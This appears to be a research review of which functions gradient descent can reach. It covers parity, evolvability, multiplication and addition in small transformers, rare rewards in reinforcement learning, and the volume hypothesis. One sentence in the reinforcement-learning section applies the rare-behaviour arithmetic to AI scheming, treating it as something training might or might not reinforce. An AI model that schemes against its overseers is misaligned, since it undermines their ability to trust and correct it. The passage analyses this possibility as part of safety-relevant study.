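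In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant described evolution precisely enough to allow an exact comparison. An organism is a function that responds to each situation with +1 or −1, and an ideal function gives the best response. The organism's performance is the correlation between its responses and the ideal ones, calculated as the average of their product. In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, and selection tests them on a limited sample of situations. If any variants beat the current organism by at least a set margin, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a variant that performs about as well as the current organism replaces it. A class of functions is evolvable if this process can get close to any ideal function in the class within a feasible number of generations.

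Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the evolvable classes are exactly those learnable from correlational statistical queries. In this version of Kearns's model, each query returns only how strongly a function chosen by the learner correlates with the target. As Reyzin explains, it follows immediately that every evolvable class is learnable this way, because selection depends only on correlations that a learner can also measure. To prove the converse, Feldman builds a mutation scheme in which the success or failure of variants answers the learner's queries. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to targets that change slowly.

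Gradient descent with a squared loss also gets its information about the target from correlations between the correct answers and each weight's g. If the measurements are inexact, neither process can therefore learn parity on evenly random bits. Gradient descent's only advantage over random mutation is that it uses existing correlations faster. Sexual reproduction doesn't make parity learnable either. According to a result of Varun Kanade's that Reyzin describes, recombination lets evolution run many correlational queries in parallel, which can save generations.

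Feldman's theorem is less informative about which functions evolution can reach in nature. It guarantees that *some* mutation scheme works for each learnable class, but the proof uses mutations designed for the purpose, and real mutations may not suit the function in question. The impossibility results carry over to biology more easily because they apply to every mutation scheme that fits Valiant's model.

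### Starting weights that escape the limit

Gradient descent has a similar gap between what it can learn in principle and what it learns from ordinary starting weights. Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that SGD with one example per step can learn anything an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity. They choose starting weights that make the network's training updates carry out the steps of another learning algorithm. These weights don't depend on the function the network has to learn, and the method tolerates a modest amount of noise.

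The result fails when each step averages over a large enough batch. Abbe and Sandon prove that no starting weights let gradient descent on such batches, with a little noise, learn random parities in a feasible number of steps. Averaging over many examples hides details that a single example still contains. It would therefore be wrong to say that SGD can never learn parity. But nobody trains networks from the starting weights used in that result, and those weights violate the condition that a reachable model must come from an ordinary starting point. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that networks with random starting weights do fail on such targets, even without added noise.

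A lower bound for a whole class of functions doesn't show that every function in the class is hard to learn. Reyzin notes that no statistical query method can efficiently learn every decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests that ends in an answer. The proof uses trees that encode parity functions, and the trees that matter in practice may be much easier. For parity itself, though, Abbe and Sandon point out that random starting weights treat all the input bits alike. So if noisy full-batch training fails on a randomly chosen set of bits, it will also fail on any typical fixed set of the same size.

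### Hidden progress on small parities

The number of bits a parity depends on greatly affects how hard it is to learn. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained ordinary networks on sparse parities, which depend on only a few of the input bits. They tested inputs of up to 30 bits with two to four relevant bits, using 15 network designs and a wide range of batch sizes. In nearly every setting, at least a fifth of the runs solved the task within 100,000 steps at one or more of the learning rates. This is compatible with the failures that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found at around 30 bits, because their random parities used about half the bits. There are 155 million ways to choose 15 bits out of 30, but only 27,405 ways to choose four.

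In most of these runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Two findings suggest that SGD was making gradual progress during that time rather than searching at random. A random search sometimes succeeds almost at once, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early success in a million runs. The time a run took also depended mainly on its starting weights and very little on which examples it saw. Barak and colleagues explain the progress by showing that the slopes for the relevant bits start slightly larger than the others, and that training amplifies this difference step by step. They also prove that the error in an idealised network stays at 49% or more for almost all of training, even though the weights are improving steadily.

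Gradient descent finished building the parity networks even though the half-built versions were no better than guessing. This undermines a common argument from incrementalism, that training cannot build a mechanism unless half-built versions of it already do something useful. Training needs a detectable slope in the loss, but that slope may be far too small to show in the model's behaviour. The argument still holds when many parts must come together at once, because the number of steps grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of k.

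### Curricula and easier inputs

Engineers can also make a parity learnable by changing the training data, for example by adding intermediate labels. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks sets of k small pictures, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. When the only label was the final answer, training became much slower as k grew, until 20,000 steps produced no visible progress. Networks that also received the slopes of the individual lines as labels did far better after only 2,500 steps.

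Another method is to change which inputs the network sees. Suppose each bit is +1 three quarters of the time instead of half, so its average is 1/2. The average product of x₁ with x₁x₂x₃ is then the average of x₂x₃, which is 1/4. For an irrelevant bit such as x₄, the average product is only 1/16. With evenly random bits, both averages are zero. The uneven inputs therefore reveal the relevant bits one at a time, and a curriculum could start with them and switch to even ones once the network has found the right bits. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs have some helpful structure.

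*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) extends the gradient bound, along with this escape from it, beyond parity to any class of functions in which the output for one input reveals almost nothing about the output for another. One such class comes from learning with errors, a problem that recent encryption standards rely on. For realistic sizes and inputs spread evenly over all possibilities, the bound on the gradient's variance is around 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. But the bound also depends on how likely two random inputs are to coincide, so drawing inputs from a narrower range weakens it and may make the gradient informative again. Takhanov's experiments support this, and it would explain why recent neural-network attacks on such encryption first convert the data into a narrower form.

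So whether gradient descent can build a function depends on the training data as well as on the function. Gradient descent may be unable to reach a model from one training set but reach it easily from another that contains different examples of the same rule.

### Failures on ordinary targets

Parity is hard to learn because its gradient is so weak. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* proves, for a related kind of network, that parity can be hard even when the landscape has no bad local minima. Training can also get stuck on much more ordinary targets. Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with teacher and student networks in which they kept the teacher's size fixed and varied how its units were arranged. In one group of teachers, the units responded to input directions that were as different as possible, and half raised the output while half lowered it.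 In another, all the units responded to similar directions and raised the output. A third group had random directions.

In almost all settings, students reached a perfect fit most often when the teacher's units were very different and least often when they were similar. Some failed because a unit drifted out of the range of the data, where it was always off or always on. Others got stuck with every unit still in range. In a simplified case with two units, both of the student's units copied the same teacher unit and left the other unmatched.

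These results show that two functions can need networks of the same size but differ greatly in how easily gradient descent reaches them. But part of the difficulty comes from the training setup. Sandbrink and colleagues substantially raised the success rates by increasing the learning rate of the output weights or reducing that of the biases, the adjustable thresholds at which units switch on. A student's failure under one setup therefore doesn't prove that small steps cannot reach the solution.

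None of this theory yet covers the large nonlinear networks that people use. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists extending these exact accounts of staged learning to practical networks as an open problem. Researchers can't calculate the leap from a formula for a real task such as multiplying long numbers, so they have to train networks and see where the networks fail.

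## Where do trained networks miss solutions that they could represent?

When a network fails to learn a task, either its architecture cannot perform the task or training has missed weights that would have worked. To tell which, researchers need working weights for the same architecture. They have such weights for long multiplication, which small transformers fail to learn from questions and answers alone. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process text in short pieces called tokens, and their attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

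### Multiplying four-digit numbers

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer, with four attention heads per layer, to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. After 13 passes through 80,800 examples, it got about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of whole products, even on the examples it had trained on. Continuing to 60 passes changed nothing, and a 12-layer network did no better.

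The same two-layer network learned to multiply when it was trained with a method called implicit chain-of-thought. At first, each training example contained the whole written calculation between the question and the answer. After each pass through the data, Bai and colleagues deleted eight more tokens from the start of the calculation, until only the question and the answer were left. The network then got all 1,000 test products right without writing out any calculation. So weights that solve the task exist, but standard training does not find them.

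The two networks differ in how they combine distant digits. In long multiplication, each digit of the answer comes from a column total, which is a sum of one-digit products plus the carry from the column to its right. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. With longer numbers, the middle columns have the most products, and these products combine digits that are far apart in the text.

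Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured how the outputs changed. In the successful network, the middle digits of the answer depended on all the input digits they should, while the failed network lacked some of the long-range dependencies. The successful network's first-layer heads each attend to a pair of digits and store information about their product at an earlier position in the text. Heads in the second layer then collect the products needed for a column.

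With standard training, the network first learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, then the third-lowest. It never learned the four in between. The only remaining errors were in those four digits, and they still produced gradients, but the losses on those digits stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network was stuck in a local optimum, a point from which no small change to its weights lowers the loss.

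### Parts that pay off only together

Storing a product in one part of the network and retrieving it in another are each useless without the other. As in the two-weight network, each part therefore gets little gradient while the other is weak. If u is the strength of storage, v is the strength of retrieval and the loss is (uv − 1)², then when both start at 0.01, the slope of the loss with respect to u has a magnitude of only about 0.02.

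Multiplication has a further difficulty, because a partly complete column total says little about its last digit. The fourth digit from the right depends on four products. Leave carries aside, and let every input digit be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. One can then calculate how well a network could do if it knew only some of the products:

| Products known | Best possible accuracy on the digit | Share of the variance in the column total explained |
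|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0% |
| 1 | 11.6% | 25% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Finding one product improves accuracy on the digit by less than a percentage point, while adding the last one improves it by 73 percentage points. Parity is more extreme, because no part improves accuracy at all until the last one is added. Progress toward the column total is gradual, because each product brings the network a quarter of the way there.

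This suggests training the network directly on the column total. Bai and colleagues did this by adding a second loss that measured how accurately a linear formula could read the column total from two attention heads in the second layer. With this loss added, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps. In the example with u and v, adding (u − 1)² to the loss has a similar effect. The slope for u grows from about 0.02 to about 2 and no longer depends on retrieval. Once u is close to 1, the slope for v is also about 2.

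Written-out reasoning steps work in much the same way. Each token of the calculation has its own loss, so a network can learn to write 48 for 12 × 4 before it can use the result. Later tokens can then build on that result. Deleting the tokens a few at a time makes the network learn to do the calculation internally in small stages, each starting from a network that already does almost everything required. *Certification from Examples is Hard* also uses intermediate targets for binary addition.

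In the 2026 paper, a small transformer also learns to predict the sum and carry of each column, but it is not given these targets when it is tested after training.

Both remedies require someone to already know the intermediate values. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their extra target suits only this task, and hope for more general ones. Other changes can also help. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a pretrained model with two billion weights reached 95% on multiplication after further training. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) cites a result by Qiu and colleagues, who raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by combining reversed output, deeper networks, balanced examples and a curriculum from short numbers to long ones.

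Wei argues that the long-range dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line. He arranged the one-digit products of two binary numbers in a grid, where long multiplication needs only repeated exchanges between neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights learned the rule for these exchanges in about 15 seconds. After training on numbers of two to six bits, it multiplied every test pair correctly, including numbers of 4,096 bits. However, the setup provided much of the solution, since the grid contained all the products from the start and training supplied the correct next state for every step. A transformer and four other designs also learned the single steps perfectly, but failed when repeating them on larger grids. Wei's result therefore shows that multiplication isn't inherently hard to learn, but not that ordinary training would find the solution from plain questions and answers.

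### Adding ten-digit numbers

In AdderBoard, a public contest run by the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos, people compete to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. They can train the network or set its weights by hand. Papailiopoulos began by asking two AI coding tools to train the smallest transformer they could, and they produced networks with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters, or adjustable numbers. By April 2026, the smallest trained network on the board had 62 parameters, and the smallest hand-set one had 10.

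Smaller networks of both kinds have been reported. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) trained a network with 57 parameters that got all 10,010 test sums right. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), an AI agent designed a five-parameter network that did equally well, in an eight-minute run that cost $1.05. Zarechnev calls the size ratio between the smallest trained and hand-set networks the "discoverability gap". He put it at about 1.4, because the smallest hand-set networks he knew of had 36 to 40 parameters. With the five-parameter network, it is more than 11.

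Hand-set networks can use very sharp thresholds, which is one likely reason for the gap. A column produces a carry at a sum of 10 but not at 9, and a designer can choose weights large enough to make the network's response equally abrupt. But a steep threshold is nearly flat on either side, so the gradient gives little indication of where to move it. Zarechnev attributes part of his network's extra size to the softer thresholds that training finds. Mejri (2026), in *Differentiable Horn Programs*, describes a similar trade-off for a network that draws conclusions from if-then rules. He gives weights that make its deductions exact, but warns that gradient descent may not find them and that sharper thresholds could slow learning.

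The factor of 11 doesn't measure what gradient descent can reach, because the trained and hand-set networks have different architectures and each record is only the smallest network found so far. The trained record also fell from 6,080 to 57 as contestants improved the architecture and the training data.

Zarechnev's experiments with training data are better evidence, because the network stayed almost the same. Long chains of carries, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, are very rare in random sums. When carry-heavy sums made up 30% of the early examples, only about one seed in ten produced a network that could add. When he started at 80% and reduced the share on a fixed schedule, all three seeds succeeded. Three seeds is a small sample, but the result suggests that many of the earlier runs failed because of their training data, not because the network lacked suitable weights to find.

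The order in which a network writes the digits of a sum matters too. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) points out that if the network starts with the lowest digit, each digit depends only on one digit from each number and the carry, whereas if it starts with the highest, that first digit can depend on every digit of both numbers. Writing the lowest digit first therefore reduces how much the network must learn before it gets anything right.

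### Networks that learned what they could represent

In some networks, no gap appears between the solutions they can represent and those they learn. In *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that learned arithmetic that wraps around after 97, as hours on a clock wrap around after 12. They represented each number as a point on a circle, so that multiplying two points adds their angles. The networks used holomorphic activations, which are smooth functions of complex numbers, and each unit raised its input to a fixed power. A network that takes fifth powers always combines exactly five copies of its inputs, so it can compute 2a + 3b but not 2a + 2b, however many units it has.

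Kam and colleagues trained networks with five different powers on 39 tasks, using three seeds for each combination. In 584 of the 585 runs, the network succeeded exactly when, according to the theory, it could represent the task. The exception was one run on a + 5b with sixth powers, which succeeded after they trained it for longer and limited the size of the gradients.

Although 584 of the 585 runs agreed with the theory, success was mathematically impossible in 510 of the 585, so only the other 75 tested whether training finds solutions that exist. A follow-up experiment, in which the network could also learn how to represent its input numbers, provided many more such tests. According to the theory, 38 of the 39 tasks were then solvable at every power, all except a × b. Training solved all 38 at every power and with every seed, from two different kinds of starting values, and failed on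 a × b.

Solutions to these tasks are unusually easy to build in steps. The network's output is a weighted sum of a few fixed terms, and in the original experiment each solvable task needs only one of them. Each term can reduce the loss without the others, unlike the stored products in multiplication. The study therefore shows that a gap between representable and reachable functions isn't inevitable, but it gives little reason to expect that larger networks have no gap.

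### Rewards for behaviour that almost never occurs

In the experiments so far, the training data contained correct answers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts, and training makes the attempts that earn high rewards more likely. Let π(y) be the probability that the model makes attempt y, and R(y) the reward for it. The expected reward is

J = Σ π(y) R(y),

where the sum runs over all possible attempts. Changing the weights changes π but not the reward for a given attempt, so ∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y). Because ∇log π = ∇π/π, we can replace ∇π with π∇log π:

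∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = E[R ∇log π].

The E is the average over the model's own attempts, so training can estimate this policy gradient by sampling attempts and scoring them. But an attempt the model rarely makes contributes very little to the average, however good it is.

Suppose one behaviour earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the model produces the behaviour with probability p = one in a billion. Suppose also that a single adjustable score z controls this probability through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The derivative of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, so the policy gradient is p(1 − p), or about one billionth. In practice, the gradient is estimated from sampled attempts. The chance of seeing the behaviour in a million attempts is about 0.1%, and if it doesn't occur, the estimated gradient is exactly zero.

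Training on a written example of the behaviour would make the slope about a billion times larger. When a model learns to imitate a text, training increases log p directly, so the slope is 1 − p, which is almost 1.

Rewards for partial success can also help training find a behaviour. Suppose the behaviour consists of nine independent choices, and the model makes each one correctly one time in ten. It would then get all nine right one time in a billion. If every correct choice earned a reward, the model would get the first one right about once in ten attempts, and training could make that choice reliable before moving on to the next. The same arithmetic would apply to scheming if it earned no reward until it was complete.

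*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rewards for training a model with 0.8 billion weights to answer questions using a search tool. One reward gave credit only for answers that exactly matched the correct one, while the other two gave partial credit. Training with the exact-match reward produced the worst results with all three seeds, even when the test counted only exact matches. The paper suggests that this may be due to how much rewards vary between attempts, but does not establish it.

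### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Language models usually learn to predict text, which produces a base model, before they start reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives the base model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They often measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning can therefore greatly improve pass@1 without making any problem newly solvable.

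*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning that a computer can check. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better when both had many. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could.

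Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's success. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. They also report that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but they tested this on only two problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) likewise concludes that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable without expanding what it can solve.

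The opposing results come partly from longer training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning can first narrow a model's range by concentrating on answers that already work, then expand it later by exploring more widely. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to write precise descriptions of what programs should do, cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that prolonged training helped most where the starting model was weak. In AuXSpec's own comparison, which allowed up to 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 33 problems only after reinforcement learning and one only before it.

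Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested both ordinary reinforcement learning and a modified version. The table gives results for ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Study | Attempts (k) | Change in pass@k after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, one mathematics test with a 32-billion-weight model | 128 | down about 9 points |
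| *What Broke & Why*, a 14-billion-weight model | 64 | down 3.4 points, from 66.7% to 63.3% |
| Cai and colleagues, average over five models | 256 | down 0.5 points |
| *AuXSpec*, a 27-billion-weight model | 256 | up 10.6 points, from 85.7% to 96.3% |

The gains appear in more than one task. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a model to navigate mazes from images. The base model never solved a maze of five or more steps, even with 512 attempts, while the trained model managed about six steps. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some mathematics problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable during training.

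Such results refute the claim that reinforcement learning can never extend what a model solves in a realistic number of attempts, but they don't show that reinforcement learning can reinforce something the model never does. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, yet a long training run may include enough attempts for it to succeed. Training on easier problems may also teach skills that make harder ones solvable, as training on short mazes plausibly does for longer ones.

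Cai and colleagues study a common method in which the model attempts each problem several times and training favours attempts that score above the group's average. They show that if all the attempts fail, every score equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes the related point that, without outside help, this kind of training mainly changes the probabilities of solutions that the model already samples.

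Worked solutions from a stronger model can help a model reach solutions that it would be very unlikely to find by itself. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked 20 problems that the model solved rarely or never, showed it a stronger model's worked solutions, and then continued reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models. Yue and colleagues also found that a model could exceed its base model's range after learning from a stronger model's solutions.

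### Agents that shape their own training data

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so its behavior affects which examples it gets next, unlike in training on a fixed dataset. Suppose a model can use a familiar method that works half the time or an unfamiliar one that works 90% of the time, and it tries the unfamiliar one in 1% of its attempts. In a batch of 100 attempts, there is a 37% chance that it never tries the better method. Learning from successes with the familiar method can then make the model try the better one even less often.

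On average, the policy gradient still favours the better method, but at this point it is about 25 times weaker than it would be if the agent used both methods equally often. Chance can therefore have a large effect early on, and two agents that start out identical may end up using different methods. This seed sensitivity arises because rarely used behaviour gets few opportunities to improve.

An agent's actions can also change the situations it encounters. A cleaning robot that never opens a certain door collects no data about the room behind it, so it can't learn that the room needs cleaning. A similar feedback loop can arise in supervised training if the choice of examples depends on the network's performance. Zarechnev's first curriculum removed carry-heavy sums whenever accuracy rose above a threshold. Accuracy then fell, the sums came back, and the cycle repeated without settling. He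 broke the cycle by reducing the share of carry-heavy sums on a fixed schedule instead.

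## Does training behave as if it could jump straight to the finished model?

When several models fit the training data equally well, building a model in steps may affect which of them gradient descent reaches. The random sampler doesn't build models in steps, so if it produces each kind of model as often as SGD does, the order of construction doesn't affect how likely each kind is. One could then predict the results of training based only on how much of weight space each kind of model fills.

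Suppose two functions f and g both fit the training data S, and random weights compute f once in 10⁸ draws and g once in 10¹⁰. Then P_B(f|S), the chance that random weights that fit S compute f, is 100 times P_B(g|S). If P_SGD, the chance that training ends at a given function, is the same for both, then gradient descent has favoured g by a factor of 100 compared with random sampling.

### Comparing the odds function by function

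Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each setting they studied. In their main experiment, the networks learned to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. Each network had two layers of 1,024 units and trained on 10,000 images until it first labelled all of them correctly. Runs that never got that far did not count, so the experiment leaves out failures like those on parity and long multiplication and shows only which of the successful models training finds.

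There are about 10³⁰ ways to label the 100 test images used to tell functions apart, and a network this large can produce any of those labelings while still fitting the training data.

Mingard and colleagues estimated the sampler's odds with a Gaussian process. Across random networks of infinite width, the outputs for any set of images have a joint Gaussian distribution, and the architecture determines how strongly the outputs for two images are correlated. Given the training labels, a standard formula then yields the distribution of outputs on the other images. They drew a million functions from this distribution and compared them with the functions that a million SGD runs had found.

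Out of the 10³⁰ possible functions, the same few tens made up 90% of the probability under both methods, and their two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the sampler's draws. On average, the SGD networks mislabelled 1.88% of the test images and the sampled functions 1.61%. The probabilities were also strongly correlated for pictures of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the upper atmosphere, and for several other optimisers and network designs.

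A factor of ten is tiny on a scale of 10³⁰, but it could still change which of two common functions is more likely. If the sampler is three times as likely to produce one function as the other, a tenfold shift in either probability can reverse their order.

Some of the differences were systematic. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, the average error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% as the batch size went from 32 to 512. Quadrupling the learning rate lowered it to 2.14%. The sampler has no batch size or learning rate, so its odds cannot exactly match the results at all of these settings. Mingard and colleagues regard such differences as second-order effects, which matter to engineers but don't explain why networks generalise at all.

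The match was much worse when Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The gradient-trained networks then got 13.4% of test images wrong, against 5.8% for the sampler. Functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the sampler's draws, but only 24.3% of the training runs. They attribute this to noisy labels making the volumes of the competing functions less unequal, so that other influences on training have more effect. This fits their argument that catchments follow volumes only when the volumes differ enormously. The good match on clean digits may therefore not carry over to tasks where very different solutions fill similar amounts of weight space.

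Even a perfect match in this experiment would leave some differences between models undetected. A network that behaves oddly on one input in 10,000 has a 99% chance of behaving normally on all 100 test images, and would then count as the same function as a network without the quirk. Two networks that reach the same labels through different circuits would also count as the same function. A million runs are also too few to estimate the probability of a function that training produces once in a billion.

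Mingard and colleagues also compare their result with one from biology. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, folds into shapes, and many different sequences can fold into the same shape. Models of evolution by random mutation predict that the chance of reaching a shape is roughly proportional to the share of sequences that produce it, and natural RNA shows a similar pattern. So although small steps sometimes restrict the result, as with the giraffe's nerve, a process that moves by single mutations can reach each shape with nearly the same odds as picking a sequence at random.

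### Why random networks favour simple functions

A sampler that picked evenly among functions would be useless, because more than half of the 10³⁰ functions get between 47 and 53 of the 100 test images wrong, and only about one in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong. The actual sampler does well because it draws weights rather than functions, and most settings of the weights compute simple functions, a tendency called simplicity bias.

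Suppose a network computes a certain function whenever five of its weights each fall within a particular tenth of their range, whatever values the other weights take. Random weights will compute that function about once in 100,000 draws. A more complicated function that constrains 20 weights in the same way will come up about once in 10²⁰ draws. Real networks are much less tidy, but *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews evidence that the probability of random weights computing a function falls roughly exponentially as the function's complexity rises. On MNIST, Mingard and colleagues measured complexity by how many test images lay close to the boundary between labels, and found that simpler functions had higher probability and made fewer errors.

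Pakman and colleagues also summarise an argument for why guessing can generalise even in networks with far more weights than training examples. Suppose random weights compute the correct function with probability one in a million. The sampler then makes at most about a million draws on average before it stops. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 175 random training examples with probability 0.9¹⁷⁵, or about 10⁻⁸, so the chance of accepting such a function before finding the correct one is about 1%. This calculation uses the probability of the correct function but not the number of weights. If random networks almost never compute the correct function, the sampler needs more examples.

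Pakman and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias is the more basic idea, and that the volume hypothesis follows from it. The bias towards simple functions exists before anyone chooses a task, but whether the networks that fill most of the low-loss region generalise well depends on the task.

### Guessing the weights of small networks

Researchers can run the sampler itself if the task is small enough. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) did this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, and also trained networks with other gradient-free methods. The networks found by guessing did about as well on new data as those trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the shape of the loss landscape can explain why networks generalise, without any special contribution from gradient descent.

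Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the similarity between SGD and guessing to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly from between −1 and 1, instead of using the standard scaling, which keeps a network's outputs moderate. Peleg and Hein used 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7 and produced 2,000 networks with each method. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With properly scaled starting weights, SGD averaged 96.3%, while guessing stayed about the same.

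Large starting weights hold SGD back because they make the loss almost vanish as soon as every label is right. In the loss that Peleg and Hein used, each image contributes log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the network's output for the correct digit minus its output for the wrong one. If m is 0.2, the slope with respect to m has size 0.45. Scaling up the last layer until m is 20 shrinks the slope to about two billionths, although the network gives the same labels. Training then practically stops, even if the boundary between the two digits runs very close to some of the training images. Guessing is unaffected, because the scale of a layer doesn't change the labels in these networks.

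Part of the remaining gap may arise because SGD reduces the loss further than the sampler requires, rather than because it builds the network step by step. The sampler accepts any network that labels the training images correctly, whereas SGD keeps reducing the loss, which pushes the decision boundary further from those images. When Peleg and Hein ran SGD starting from networks the sampler had accepted, test accuracy rose in almost every case. Requiring the sampled networks to reach an equally low loss would make the comparison fairer. It would also be closer to the comparison Carlsmith imagines, in which the guessed network must do as well in training as the trained one.

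Such a sampler would probably still do worse than SGD on new images. Peleg and Hein stopped SGD after a single pass through the data, when its networks had about the same range of losses as the guessed ones, after correcting for the scale of the weights. At equal loss, the SGD networks still did better on new images. This is good evidence that gradient descent favours some solutions more than their volume explains, though only for very small training sets. Larger sets are impractical to test because random guessing so rarely fits them. With two digits, coin tosses label 16 images correctly about once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 images, where Peleg and Hein stopped, about once in four billion. With all ten digits, even 30 images would take about 10³⁰ attempts.

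### Counting networks instead of drawing them

Physicists can estimate how many states of a material have a given energy without listing them all, and the same methods work for neural networks. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one of these methods to a tiny network that learned to separate points on spirals. Among the weight settings with no training errors, those that took up the most volume in weight space had very high test accuracy.

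*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to more tasks with a method that moves the weights like particles in a simulated fluid. In many of these tasks, the typical network with a low training loss did at least as well on new data as one trained with carefully tuned SGD. This advantage was smaller in wider networks, and in one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

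Pakman and colleagues suspected that Yang's and Peleg's teams disagreed because they had used different amounts of data. To test this, they needed to count the networks that fit training sets too large for guessing to find such networks. They gave each weight one of two values, +1 or −1, so a network with 75,958 weights has 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk, to estimate how many of those settings have each level of accuracy.

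Suppose that a million settings reach 70% test accuracy and a thousand reach 90%. An ordinary random walk would spend about 1,000 times as long at 70% as at 90%. The Wang–Landau walk keeps a running estimate g of the number of settings at each level, and each step goes as follows:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and measure the new accuracy.
2. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1.
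3. Multiply g for the current level by a fixed factor, which makes the walk less likely to return there.

Once the walk spends about equal time at both levels, the ratio between the estimates must be roughly 1,000 to 1. The algorithm then repeats the process with a smaller factor to make the estimates more precise.

Pakman and colleagues tracked training and test accuracy together, and ran several walks in parallel over overlapping ranges. Each step required testing a network on thousands of images, so the longest run took 645 hours. They also trained the same networks with a version of gradient descent adapted to two-valued weights. The table shows how many percentage points higher the test accuracy of these trained networks was than that of the typical network that fits all the training images. The first number in each pair is for gradient descent on the full data, and the second is for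 SGD with small batches. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing pictures.

| Images and network | 30 training images | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 / 27.4 | 16.6 / 11.7 | 13.5 / 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 / 16.7 | 8.3 / 6.5 | 12.6 / 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 / 27.1 | 15.4 / 14.9 | 11.9 / 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 / 24.6 | 14.4 / 7.3 | 9.1 / 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 / 17.5 | 11.3 / 6.1 | 5.4 / 6.8 |
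| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 / 25.6 | 15.5 / 14.9 | 11.5 / 11.7 |

All twelve leads shrink between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, eight shrink further and four grow, three of them by about a point or less. The fourth is full gradient descent's lead with the deeper network on MNIST, which rises from 8.3 to 12.6 points, but that network's accuracy also varied by several points from run to run. Gradient training stays ahead in every case, by at least 5.4 points.

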